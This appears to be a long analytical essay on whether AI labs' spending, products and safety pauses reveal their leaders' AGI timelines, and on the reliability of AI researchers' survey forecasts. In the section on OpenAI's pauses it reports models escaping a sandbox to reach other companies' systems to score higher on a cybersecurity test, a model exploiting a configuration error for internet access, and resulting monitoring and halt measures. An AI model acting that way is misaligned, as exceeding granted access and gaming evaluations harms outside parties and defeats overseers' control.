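How a lab divides its computing power is another test of whether its leaders believe their dates. A company might put most of it into research if it were trying to reach AGI quickly, or into serving customers if it wanted to rely on income from its current models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, compared how three labs split their compute spending between research and serving customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so research made up about 60%. The research share was higher at two Chinese companies, MiniMax (79% in the first three quarters of that year) and Z.ai (95% in the first half).

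Z.ai ranks highest of the three on this measure, more likely because it had few customers than because it believed most strongly in AGI. Its revenue for those six months was $27 million, against expenses of $312 million. Epoch's figures for Anthropic are also rough. They come from The Information's reporting of the company's projections, and Epoch worked out the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin of 40%.

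Amodei's account of how labs divide their compute between research and customers makes that split an even poorer guide to their beliefs about timing. He said a lab chooses its total compute in advance, and demand then largely determines how much goes to research. If demand is lower than expected, the lab loses money and uses the spare capacity for research, while higher demand brings a profit but leaves less compute for research. He added that doubling an already large research budget improves the model only modestly, so even a lab that expected AGI soon would stop well short of putting everything into research. Any lab that wants to sell frontier models has to do some research, because otherwise a competitor's next model would take its customers within months.

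A lab's choices would be stronger evidence of what it believes about AGI timing if they required a sacrifice. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much compute, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI said it did this to protect the service for existing subscribers. Turning away paying customers to protect research would be a sign of conviction, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI could have moved capacity over from research.

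### Advertising, apps and staff

Skeptics give more weight to what the labs sell. They argue that a company expecting AGI within two years should put its best engineers and all its spare chips into building it, rather than into a video app, advertising or a shopping agent. AGI would be worth far more than these products and would make most of them obsolete. The hosts summarized in TBPN Digest discussed OpenAI in these terms in November 2025. Some observers took its video app Sora and its other consumer products as a sign that Altman's belief in AGI was weakening.

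The usual reply is that labs need revenue to fund AGI development. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic planned to be profitable in 2028, when it might have genius-level AI and could spend every dollar on more of it. Amodei said that such forecasts were very uncertain, and that a lab which put all its compute into training "couldn't buy more compute the next year," because it would have no revenue and could not raise money. A lab leader who expects AGI soon and needs $100 billion for the next data center therefore has a strong reason to sell whatever people will buy.

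How long a product takes to pay for itself is a fair way to judge between the two sides. A product that costs $1 billion to develop and earns $600 million a year pays for itself in 20 months, so it is worth building whether a company expects AGI in two years or in thirty. If it earns only $150 million a year, it takes almost seven years, and only a company that expects AGI in thirty years has a good reason to build it. Subscriptions to an existing model clearly pay for themselves fast enough to make sense on either timeline. An advertising business needs salespeople, measurement tools and advertisers' trust, and may take years to reach its full size, so it is somewhat better evidence that a company expects AGI to be far off.

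Even that evidence is limited, because very few lab leaders claim to be certain. If Amodei gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years, he should also plan for the other 50%, because a company with investors still has to earn money if AGI comes later. A product that is slow to make money counts against a leader who says AGI will definitely arrive in two years, but not much against one who says it probably will.

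OpenAI's record since November 2025 is also a reason not to infer too much from its products. Ten months after the hosts' discussion, an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman as saying he had not expected this so soon. Anyone who had inferred from Sora that OpenAI's research was slowing would have been badly wrong. Altman's surprise suggests that OpenAI may have built its consumer products because it sincerely expected slower progress than it then made.

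According to the same talk-show summary, the hosts saw selling or leasing compute to others as a sign of doubt. They reasoned that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, would keep every chip for himself if he truly believed in AGI. Yet Huang called Astra AGI in September 2026, and Nvidia was still selling chips. The hosts were really testing whether Huang thinks one company will take nearly all the profits from AGI. He could expect AGI next year and still think that selling chips to everyone was the best business.

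Anthropic had about 2,500 staff in February 2026, by Amodei's count, but its growth is weak evidence for or against his dates. A lab that expects AI to replace its researchers in two years should still hire anyone who can bring the next model forward by a few weeks. It has less reason to hire beginners who need three years of training, or to plan offices for 2035. Doing either would count against an early date, although a lab might also hire beginners because they cost little and learn to use AI quickly.

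Employees may sell most of their shares in their company even if they think the shares are worth more than the sale price, because keeping them all would be too risky. Suppose an employee has all her savings in the shares and believes they have a 50% chance of tripling and a 50% chance of becoming worthless. On average she expects a gain of 50%, but she has an even chance of losing everything. If she followed a standard rule for balancing growth against the risk of ruin, which is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, she would sell three-quarters of her shares.

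Share sales also don't reliably show when employees expect AGI. An employee could expect it in 2028 and still sell because she thinks a rival will build it, because she expects governments to seize the profits, or because she wants to spend the money while it still buys what it does today. It would be more telling if staff who could see unreleased models consistently sold less than equally rich colleagues who couldn't.

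### OpenAI's pauses

A safety measure that slows a lab's research puts the lab at a disadvantage to its competitors, so it may be a better sign of what the lab's leaders expect. OpenAI took several such measures between July and November 2026.

In July, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during a test and reached systems at two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped research models from running code or using internet tools until it had checked each type of work. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest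 planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The company's monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and automatically pauses the work if one of them reaches the internet. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

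OpenAI has described all this in terms that suggest short timelines. Its August statement cited rapid progress in its internal research as well as the incident. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a "new era" in which labs should have to document the safety of frontier training before continuing it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further and compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

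Incidents explain the timing of the two pauses better than the leaders' AGI dates do. Both pauses came after a model gained access it should not have had, and a company that expected AGI in 2050 would also stop work after its software broke into another company's systems. Altman called the July incident OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

OpenAI also faced outside pressure. In June, the US government had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve customers one by one (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Several senior people in safety and ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that he thought the August pause was a sincere effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but that more researchers would have left without it. OpenAI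 was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the same article. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped from testing environments.

Anthropic is a rough comparison, because its leaders give dates at least as early as OpenAI's. If a belief in early AGI were enough to make a lab pause, Anthropic should have paused too, but it said on August 14 that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, but they did so through internet access that staff had given them by mistake, not by breaking out of a sandbox. The two labs differed much more in what had gone wrong and how much they trusted their safeguards than in when they expected AGI.

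It is unclear whether a pause should count for or against a leader's belief in an early AGI date. The two pauses lasted 25 days together, which is 3.4% of the time left if AGI is two years away and 0.3% if it arrives in 2050. A leader who thinks AGI is near and the first company to build it will win therefore gives up more by pausing, but he also has more to fear from a badly controlled model. An early date could make him more or less likely to pause, depending on which concern is stronger. Altman told OpenAI staff in September that he hoped to coordinate a slowdown with rival labs. In a post on November 30, OpenAI proposed that all labs show adequate safeguards before pushing AI past agreed limits. It also said that its pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal did not include the first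 limit or a method for showing that a lab had met the standard.

The pauses also left much of the business unaffected. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the first pause. The July incident alone does not easily explain why OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI delayed its next big improvement because it wanted more evidence about how such a model would behave. It presumably expected a large jump in ability, since a slightly better model would not have called for that much caution. But that expectation concerns the following months, and a company can hold it and still be unsure whether AGI is three or fifteen years away.

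### The early switch to new encryption

Both labs have also brought forward an expensive move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Those computers could one day break many current encryption methods. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. The companies had expected to move their systems to those standards in several years' time, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with the most critical systems.

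This seems to fit short timelines. One reason the labs gave was that AI was advancing quickly and that "American labs are not the only research labs." They are apparently spending on the assumption that someone else's AI could soon find the same weaknesses, perhaps within the seven months they have given themselves. Few public acts give such a definite date for what a lab expects of its rivals.

However, a lab that had found a weakness in its own encryption would hurry to fix it whatever it thought about AGI. The US government was also urging everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography. Three days earlier, eight companies had endorsed that advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They included Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle, none of which has given an early date for AGI. The statement set no deadline for them, so signing it committed them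 to little. The deadline that Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves is stronger evidence, but it is evidence of what they have learned about cryptography. It would have been much better evidence about AI progress if they had set it a year earlier, based on a forecast.

### Which conduct separates early dates from late ones

Cloud companies' spending, long leases, quick-paying products, share sales and pauses after an incident would all look much the same if the people responsible expected AGI in the 2040s, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run and the labs' deadline for new encryption do suggest that the labs' leaders expected fast progress over the next year, since someone who expected AI to stall in 2027 would probably have done neither. But a fast year is compatible with both early and late AGI dates. The experts on the LEAP panel gave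 a median date of 2050 for AGI, which is consistent with AI still improving in 2027.

A listener can go wrong by treating many weak pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose each of five kinds of conduct has a 95% chance of occurring if AGI is within five years and an 80% chance if it isn't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.19. Multiplying all five ratios gives about 2.4, which would raise a 30% estimate to 50%. But rapid revenue growth could explain most of the conduct at once, because it fills data centers, justifies hiring, raises the price at which employees sell shares and makes a stock market listing possible. If revenue would have grown that fast in either case, all five together deserve hardly more weight than one, which would raise the estimate only to 34%.

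Revenue growth is some evidence about AGI, because better models have produced much of it. But a listener can see this growth in the companies' accounts without inferring anything about their leaders' beliefs.

To learn more about those beliefs, outsiders would need to see decisions that would be mistakes if one of the dates were right. A lab that can't resell its computing power might order more for 2029 than it could pay for without AGI. It could drop an otherwise profitable project because the profits wouldn't start until 2032, or promise customers a refund if its models can't do a specified job by a certain day. In the other direction, a lab with plenty of customers and capital might cut research to fund a product that will take ten years to pay off. That would be hard to reconcile with its leader saying AGI is two years away, and it would be stronger evidence of his beliefs than advertisements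 are.

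## What AI researchers' technical knowledge adds to a forecast

Most AI researchers don't speak for a company or set its budget, so there is less reason to suspect that self-interest shapes their forecasts. They also understand the technology far better than most people who forecast it. But predicting when AGI will arrive takes more than knowing how to build AI systems, and researchers don't learn the rest at work.

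### Building a system and dating a milestone

Researchers who train language models learn why training runs fail, which methods no longer produce gains, and whether a high benchmark score reflects a real ability. To forecast when AGI will arrive, they would also have to judge how fast computing power will grow across the industry, how long investors will keep paying for it, and how often technologies that seemed twenty years away have arrived on time.

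Suppose AGI needs a thousand times as much computing power as today's best models. A researcher who somehow knew this would still be unsure of the date, because AGI would be five years away if computing power grew fourfold a year and ten if it doubled each year. An economist who knew that computing power would grow fourfold a year, but not whether AGI needs a thousand or a million times as much, would also be unsure whether AGI was five or ten years away.

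Someone can build excellent AI models without being skilled at reading trends. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, attributes part of the error to misjudging the shape of the curve. After a score rises from 2% to 4%, steady progress would double it again, but people naturally expect it to gain only another two points.

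Few researchers have much practice with probabilities. The best-known survey of the field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 round, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about dates gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time. This is impossible, because AI can't be more likely to have reached a milestone in ten years than in twenty. Some of them had probably misread the form, and the other 93% didn't make this mistake, but avoiding it shows little forecasting skill.

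### What experience can and can't teach

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that people develop reliable judgment when their field has stable patterns and they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Much of machine learning meets both conditions. A researcher who thinks a change to the training data will help can often test it overnight, and may make hundreds of such guesses in a year. But a researcher who said in 2015 that AGI would come in 2045 still doesn't know whether that was a good forecast.

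Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, tested how much expertise helps when feedback is this slow. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts over nearly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They typically gave probabilities that something, such as a country's growth rate, would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average they did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability. Specialists were about as accurate in their own subject as experts from other fields, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat both. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own specialty. Those who appeared most often in the media tended to be less accurate than lesser-known ones.

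The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had left out easy questions, on which experts would have beaten the public comfortably. Tetlock's own data partly support this objection, because a group of Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than the experts. Knowledge of a subject therefore helps, but on Tetlock's questions it stopped helping at about the level of a well-informed reader.

A later study by Tetlock and three colleagues (2023) is more favorable to specialists. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting which borders would change. One plausible reason is that a weapons program requires known steps, such as enriching uranium, that a specialist can track. AI researchers may have a similar advantage for milestones whose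 remaining steps they can list, but nobody can yet list the steps to AGI.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to interest an audience but too far off for the predictor to be proved wrong soon. The paper also reported that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, and people still cite this as proof that AI researchers have no special knowledge of timing.

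That second finding was a mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, later noticed that the spreadsheet column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at a date. They accepted the correction. The error doesn't affect the clustering of dates, but the collection consists of public predictions, so it overrepresents people who wanted to publicize a date.

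The ESPAI is a better test of the clustering because it surveys people who hadn't volunteered a date. It asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. That fell to 38 years in the 2022 survey and 24 years in the 2023 survey. The forecast would not have shrunk so much if researchers had only been repeating a comfortable number. Still, the 2023 figure is within Armstrong and Sotala's popular range, as is the 2026 median forecast from LEAP's experts, which put AGI 24 years away.

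### Who answers the survey

For the 2023 round, Grace's team tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and that 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The team had first piloted the survey on two random groups of 1,003, offering payment to only one. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50.

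Critics often object that the 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond may think differently from those who did. Grace responds to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One analysis found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but it predicted only about 10% for invitation lists as long as this one, which got 15%. A survey of AI researchers with similar recruitment got 4%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their opinion of AI risk. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few dropped out after seeing the questions.

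Her team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely.

These imbalances probably matter little for the dates. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, the largest difference the team reported. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question instead of about 46%, so correcting their share would bring the average date forward by less than a year. If researchers in industry made up 30% of the field and expected HLMI ten years before academics did (both figures are invented), correcting their share would bring the average forward by about another year. Both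 corrections together are small compared with the gap of roughly twenty years between researchers' and lab leaders' dates.

It is harder to rule out that people's views on AI affected whether they answered. If the 85% who didn't answer expected HLMI ten years later than those who did, the field's true average would be eight or nine years later than the published one. In 2024 the team asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them gave reasons connected with their views on AI, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to establish whether opinion biased the results.

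A more basic weakness is that respondents put little thought into their answers. The median respondent spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey, which also covered risks, social effects and safety research. Only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Grace rightly cites such figures to show that enthusiasts don't drive the results. She also shows that people who had barely considered the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction, 5%, as the whole group. This supports using the survey to describe opinion in the field, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate, because most of them came from people for whom AGI timing was a side issue.

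Grace says AI researchers' forecasts "should be treated as rough estimates," and lists the inconsistency and unreliability of experts' predictions first among the survey's limitations. She argues that they are still worth collecting because every AI policy already depends on someone's guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of relatively well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

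### How researchers' forecasts turned out

The ESPAI also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and enough of these forecasts can now be checked to give researchers a small track record. In the table below, the 2016 forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), the two Python forecasts come from 80,000 Hours, and the last row comes from Todd.

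| Task | Survey | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2016 | About 2019 | Later than forecast |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2016 | About 2022 | Later than forecast |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | About 2026 | About 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2022 | About 2027 | 2023 or 2024 |
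| Write simple Python programs | 2023 | About 2025 | 2023 or 2024 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | December 2024 | About 2054 | Solution announced September 2026 |

The Python forecasts suggest that some researchers underestimated what AI could already do, as well as what it would do later. The task was to write readable code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant released in 2021, could do much of this before either survey. But part of the error comes from how Grace's team combines the answers. The team fits each person's answers to a curve that starts in the year of the survey, so the combined date can never fall in the past, even for a task that most respondents think AI can already do.

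Researchers had also been revising their forecasts in the wrong direction. In the newer surveys, they gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three months after that year's survey closed. By October 2023, researchers had moved their dates earlier for 21 of 32 tasks. The average shift across all 32 was one year, but they moved their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) thirteen years earlier. That is a large change to infer from a one-year shift in the tasks, so something other than a task-by-task assessment must have driven it, perhaps a general impression that the field had sped up.

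The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics, where the task was to solve one problem from a list of famous unsolved ones, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, without human help. More than 1,000 researchers answered the survey in December 2024, and their median date was about thirty years away. In September 2026, 21 months later, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd says that AI "seems to have" solved it, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI Impacts didn't publish the 2024 results until that September, so the forecast looked out of date almost as soon as it was public.

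A median of 2054 still allows for an early solution. If the chance were the same every year, there would be about a 4% chance of a solution within the first 21 months, so one surprise proves little. But the researchers also seem to have misjudged the order in which AI's abilities would develop. In the 2023 survey they expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. That order now looks wrong, regardless of when AI writes a bestseller.

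LEAP's experts also underestimated progress in mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that they gave AI an even chance of scoring 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. AI passed both marks in 2026. The experts also disagreed widely, although they all had access to the same published research. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

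Technical knowledge also gave LEAP's experts no visible advantage over superforecasters on software. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. According to Todd, a model had already reached three hours in April. Asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, the experts said 2030, the superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, so specialists in software agents might have done better. But if eight-hour tasks arrive as early as recent progress suggests, the experts will have been more accurate than the public but less accurate than the superforecasters.

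The errors in the table go both ways, so they don't show that researchers' dates for AGI are also decades too late. Researchers predicted dates that were too late for writing, code and mathematics, where AI learns from text and a computer can often check the answer. Their dates were too early for laundry and for a game that requires a feel for physics. Under the ESPAI's definition, HLMI arrives only when machines can do every task, so its date depends on the tasks that take longest to automate. A researcher's prediction for mathematics could have been 28 years too late and their HLMI date could still be right if robots take until 2047 to wire a house. The mathematics result matters more for definitions of AGI that cover only non-physical work, as LEAP's does.

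### Which researchers to believe

A survey of thousands of researchers gives a doctoral student in computer vision the same weight as someone who designs training runs at OpenAI. It seems obvious that some researchers should get more weight, but each way of choosing them has problems.

Researchers at frontier labs work with the newest systems, and people at the labs have generally expected faster progress than others have. Their expectations have been closer to the truth in code and mathematics. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. These comparisons can't show what people learn from doing frontier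 research, because the staff differ from the public in education, occupation and age, and many of them don't do research. A comparison with equally skilled academics would be more useful. The ESPAI team checked several background factors, including work in industry, and found that most had no significant link with predicted HLMI dates.

Giving extra weight to the labs' researchers also brings back the selection effect seen with founders, since 500 employees who joined because they already expected AGI soon don't hold 500 independent opinions. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics and lab researchers largely agreed on how AI would come to assist with research but disagreed on what would follow.

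Another option is to favor researchers who have studied AGI timing closely. They are more likely to know about trends in computing power, past forecasts and common forecasting errors, which ordinary technical training leaves out. But people seldom spend years studying AGI timing if they think AGI is far off, so this group probably leans toward early dates for the same reason as the labs' employees. The ESPAI's 7.6% could be tested for accuracy, since the survey records both their dates and how much they had thought about the question. Their forecasts for tasks whose outcomes are now known would show whether the extra thought had made them more accurate.

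People who know an AI system well can still disagree about what it will do in the near future. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a poll of twelve of its coauthors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, taken before an AI agent attempted open-ended research. They had full details of how the agent worked but didn't know its research questions. Two gave it a 10% chance or less of meeting the highest standard of success, nine gave it between 20% and 60%, and one gave it 95%. Their dates for AGI would presumably vary far more, since this forecast concerned a single test that was about to begin.

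Citations are the easiest credential to check, but the evidence for using them is weak. In the 2023 ESPAI, neither citation count nor years in the field made a significant difference to HLMI dates. The citation comparison covered only about 230 people, in four groups of 53 to 63, so it could have missed a gap of several years. Even if the most cited researchers did give different dates, those dates wouldn't necessarily be better, because a researcher can have tens of thousands of citations for methods that the labs no longer use.

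Choosing experts by reputation also favors people with a public position to defend. The institute behind LEAP looked for experts whom policymakers, business leaders and others "would be most inclined to consult," as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. That makes sense for a panel meant to inform policymakers, but if Tetlock's finding about media attention holds for AI, the experts officials consult first may be somewhat less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues.

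Where respondents took their first degree is the only background factor with a large and consistent effect on their forecasts. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America in all three surveys that Grace and colleagues report. Nothing suggests that an undergraduate degree from one region teaches more about AGI timing than one from the other. If the place of study can shift a forecast by 11 years while citations and experience make no clear difference, many researchers' forecasts must depend a good deal on a general outlook on technology that they had before they became experts.

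A listener who still wants to favor some researchers should pick the criterion before looking at their dates. Otherwise the listener can pick one that supports an existing view, trusting frontier labs if they expect AGI soon or senior academics if they don't. Accuracy on tasks whose outcomes are now known is the hardest criterion to manipulate, because researchers can't change the answers they gave in 2022 or 2023. The ESPAI's anonymized data are public, so anyone could group respondents by their accuracy on those tasks and compare the groups' dates for HLMI. Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks in 2023, which is too few to identify a good forecaster but might be enough to compare groups of several hundred.

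## Contradictory answers in surveys of AI researchers

A date is worth weighing as a forecast only if the person giving it would give a similar one when asked slightly differently, and most AI researchers probably would not. Katja Grace's team tested this with two experiments in the ESPAI, and in both, changing the form of the question moved the date for human-level AI by well over a decade.

In each experiment, the team randomly gives respondents different versions of a question. The groups should hold the same views on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the difference between the versions. Nobody sees both versions, so the survey doesn't show any individual researcher giving contradictory answers. But one group would presumably have given the other group's answers if the team had swapped the versions.

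### A date for each probability, or a probability for each date

Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI, the survey's all-tasks milestone, has arrived. The other half estimate the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace's team calls the first format "fixed probabilities" and the second "fixed years." The format shouldn't matter to anyone with a settled view, since someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should give that estimate in either format.

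In the 2023 survey, answers depended heavily on whether respondents chose the years themselves or the form supplied them. In the raw answers, reported in Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, respondents who chose the years gave a median of 20 years for an even chance of HLMI. When the form supplied the years, the median respondent gave HLMI only a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The median for a 10% chance also moved, from 5 years to 10. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues put the even chance 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

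The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and it does so for single jobs too. When respondents were asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among respondents who were instead asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% named a year after 2043.

One possible reason is that people take the years on the form as a hint about the sensible range. A respondent who would have written "8 years" unprompted may hesitate to give 60% for 10 years when the form also asks about 40 years. Grace and colleagues say in their preprint that they don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both the same weight.

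### All tasks or all jobs

The second experiment varies the event whose timing respondents forecast. Most get the question about HLMI, while a smaller group gets one about the full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Both versions include instructions to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

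| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Years away | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 45 and 120 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 38 and 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 and 93 | 3.9 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it at least 69 years later in all three surveys. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks what respondents think the world will look like in between. Taken literally, their answers imply that for two generations machines will do AI research better and more cheaply than people but still be unable to do some other job.

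Together, the two experiments divide the respondents into four groups. In 2023, the median respondent in the group with the earliest forecasts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043. The median respondent in the group with the latest forecasts gave it a 10% chance by 2073.

### Why the dates for tasks and jobs differ

Respondents may see a real difference between tasks and jobs. "Task" can suggest something short with clear instructions, while a job also includes deciding what needs doing and being responsible for the result. If so, HLMI is the easier milestone.

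Other answers in the same survey suggest how big this difference could be. Grace's team asked how likely AI is to be vastly better than people in all professions two years and thirty years after HLMI. The median answers were 10% and 60%. A straight line between these points reaches 50% about 24 years after HLMI, or around 2071 if HLMI arrives in 2047. Full automation should come earlier, since being vastly better than people is a higher standard than being better. Adding a median delay to a median date is rough, but it suggests that a real difference between the two milestones explains at most about a third of the 69 years.

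The two questions also come with different instructions. Only HLMI respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." This could explain the gap only if FAOL respondents were allowing for wars, pandemics or other disasters that HLMI respondents had to ignore. The published forecasts give HLMI a 20% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2047. Interpolating between them gives about 31% by 2037, compared with 10% for FAOL. Disasters would therefore have to prevent about two-thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise have been ready by 2037, 14 years after the survey. Hardly anyone expects that, so the instruction can explain only a small part of the gap.

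The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before dating FAOL, respondents had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name and date an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just written down a late year for the hardest job they can imagine is unlikely to give an earlier one for all jobs. Thinking about the hardest job may have improved the FAOL answers, because full automation depends on the slowest job. It may also have made them worse by fixing people's attention on one exotic occupation. AI Impacts could measure the effect by having some HLMI respondents name and date the hardest task first.

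While testing the questions, Grace's team noticed two possible misreadings. Some people may think of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work. The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last don't fit this well. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Health care, management and the arts made up the rest of the top five, and manual trades did not appear in it. (AI researchers may, of course, be inclined to think that work like their own is the hardest to automate.)

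Others may have estimated when machines will actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their review of the forecasting literature for RAND, where they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment." A researcher who spends a quarter of an hour on the whole survey could easily misread the question too.

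Grace and her co-authors say they do not know what causes the gap. Most likely, several of these causes each add some years, with the job exercise and the confusion with adoption adding more than the instruction about disruption. Whatever each cause contributes, most respondents seem to have no settled date in mind, because a firm belief would not shift by decades when someone asks about jobs first.

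### What an average of 2047 and 2116 would mean

One way to combine the two estimates is to average them. In 2023, the HLMI date was 24 years away and the FAOL date was 93 years away. The geometric mean of those figures is about 47 years, which gives 2070. It suits proportional errors, because 47 years is about twice the HLMI estimate and half the FAOL one. The ordinary average, 58.5 years, would give 2081 or 2082.

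2070 is the researchers' real forecast only if both questions describe the same event, researchers hold a single belief about when it will happen, and the HLMI wording halves their estimate of the years remaining while the FAOL wording doubles it. Nothing in the survey suggests that the two distortions are equal. If the job exercise mainly made people think harder, their considered view is nearer 2116, and 2070 is too early. If FAOL respondents were actually predicting when automation would be adopted, their real view is nearer 2047, and 2070 is too late. If the two questions describe different events, 2070 is not a forecast of either.

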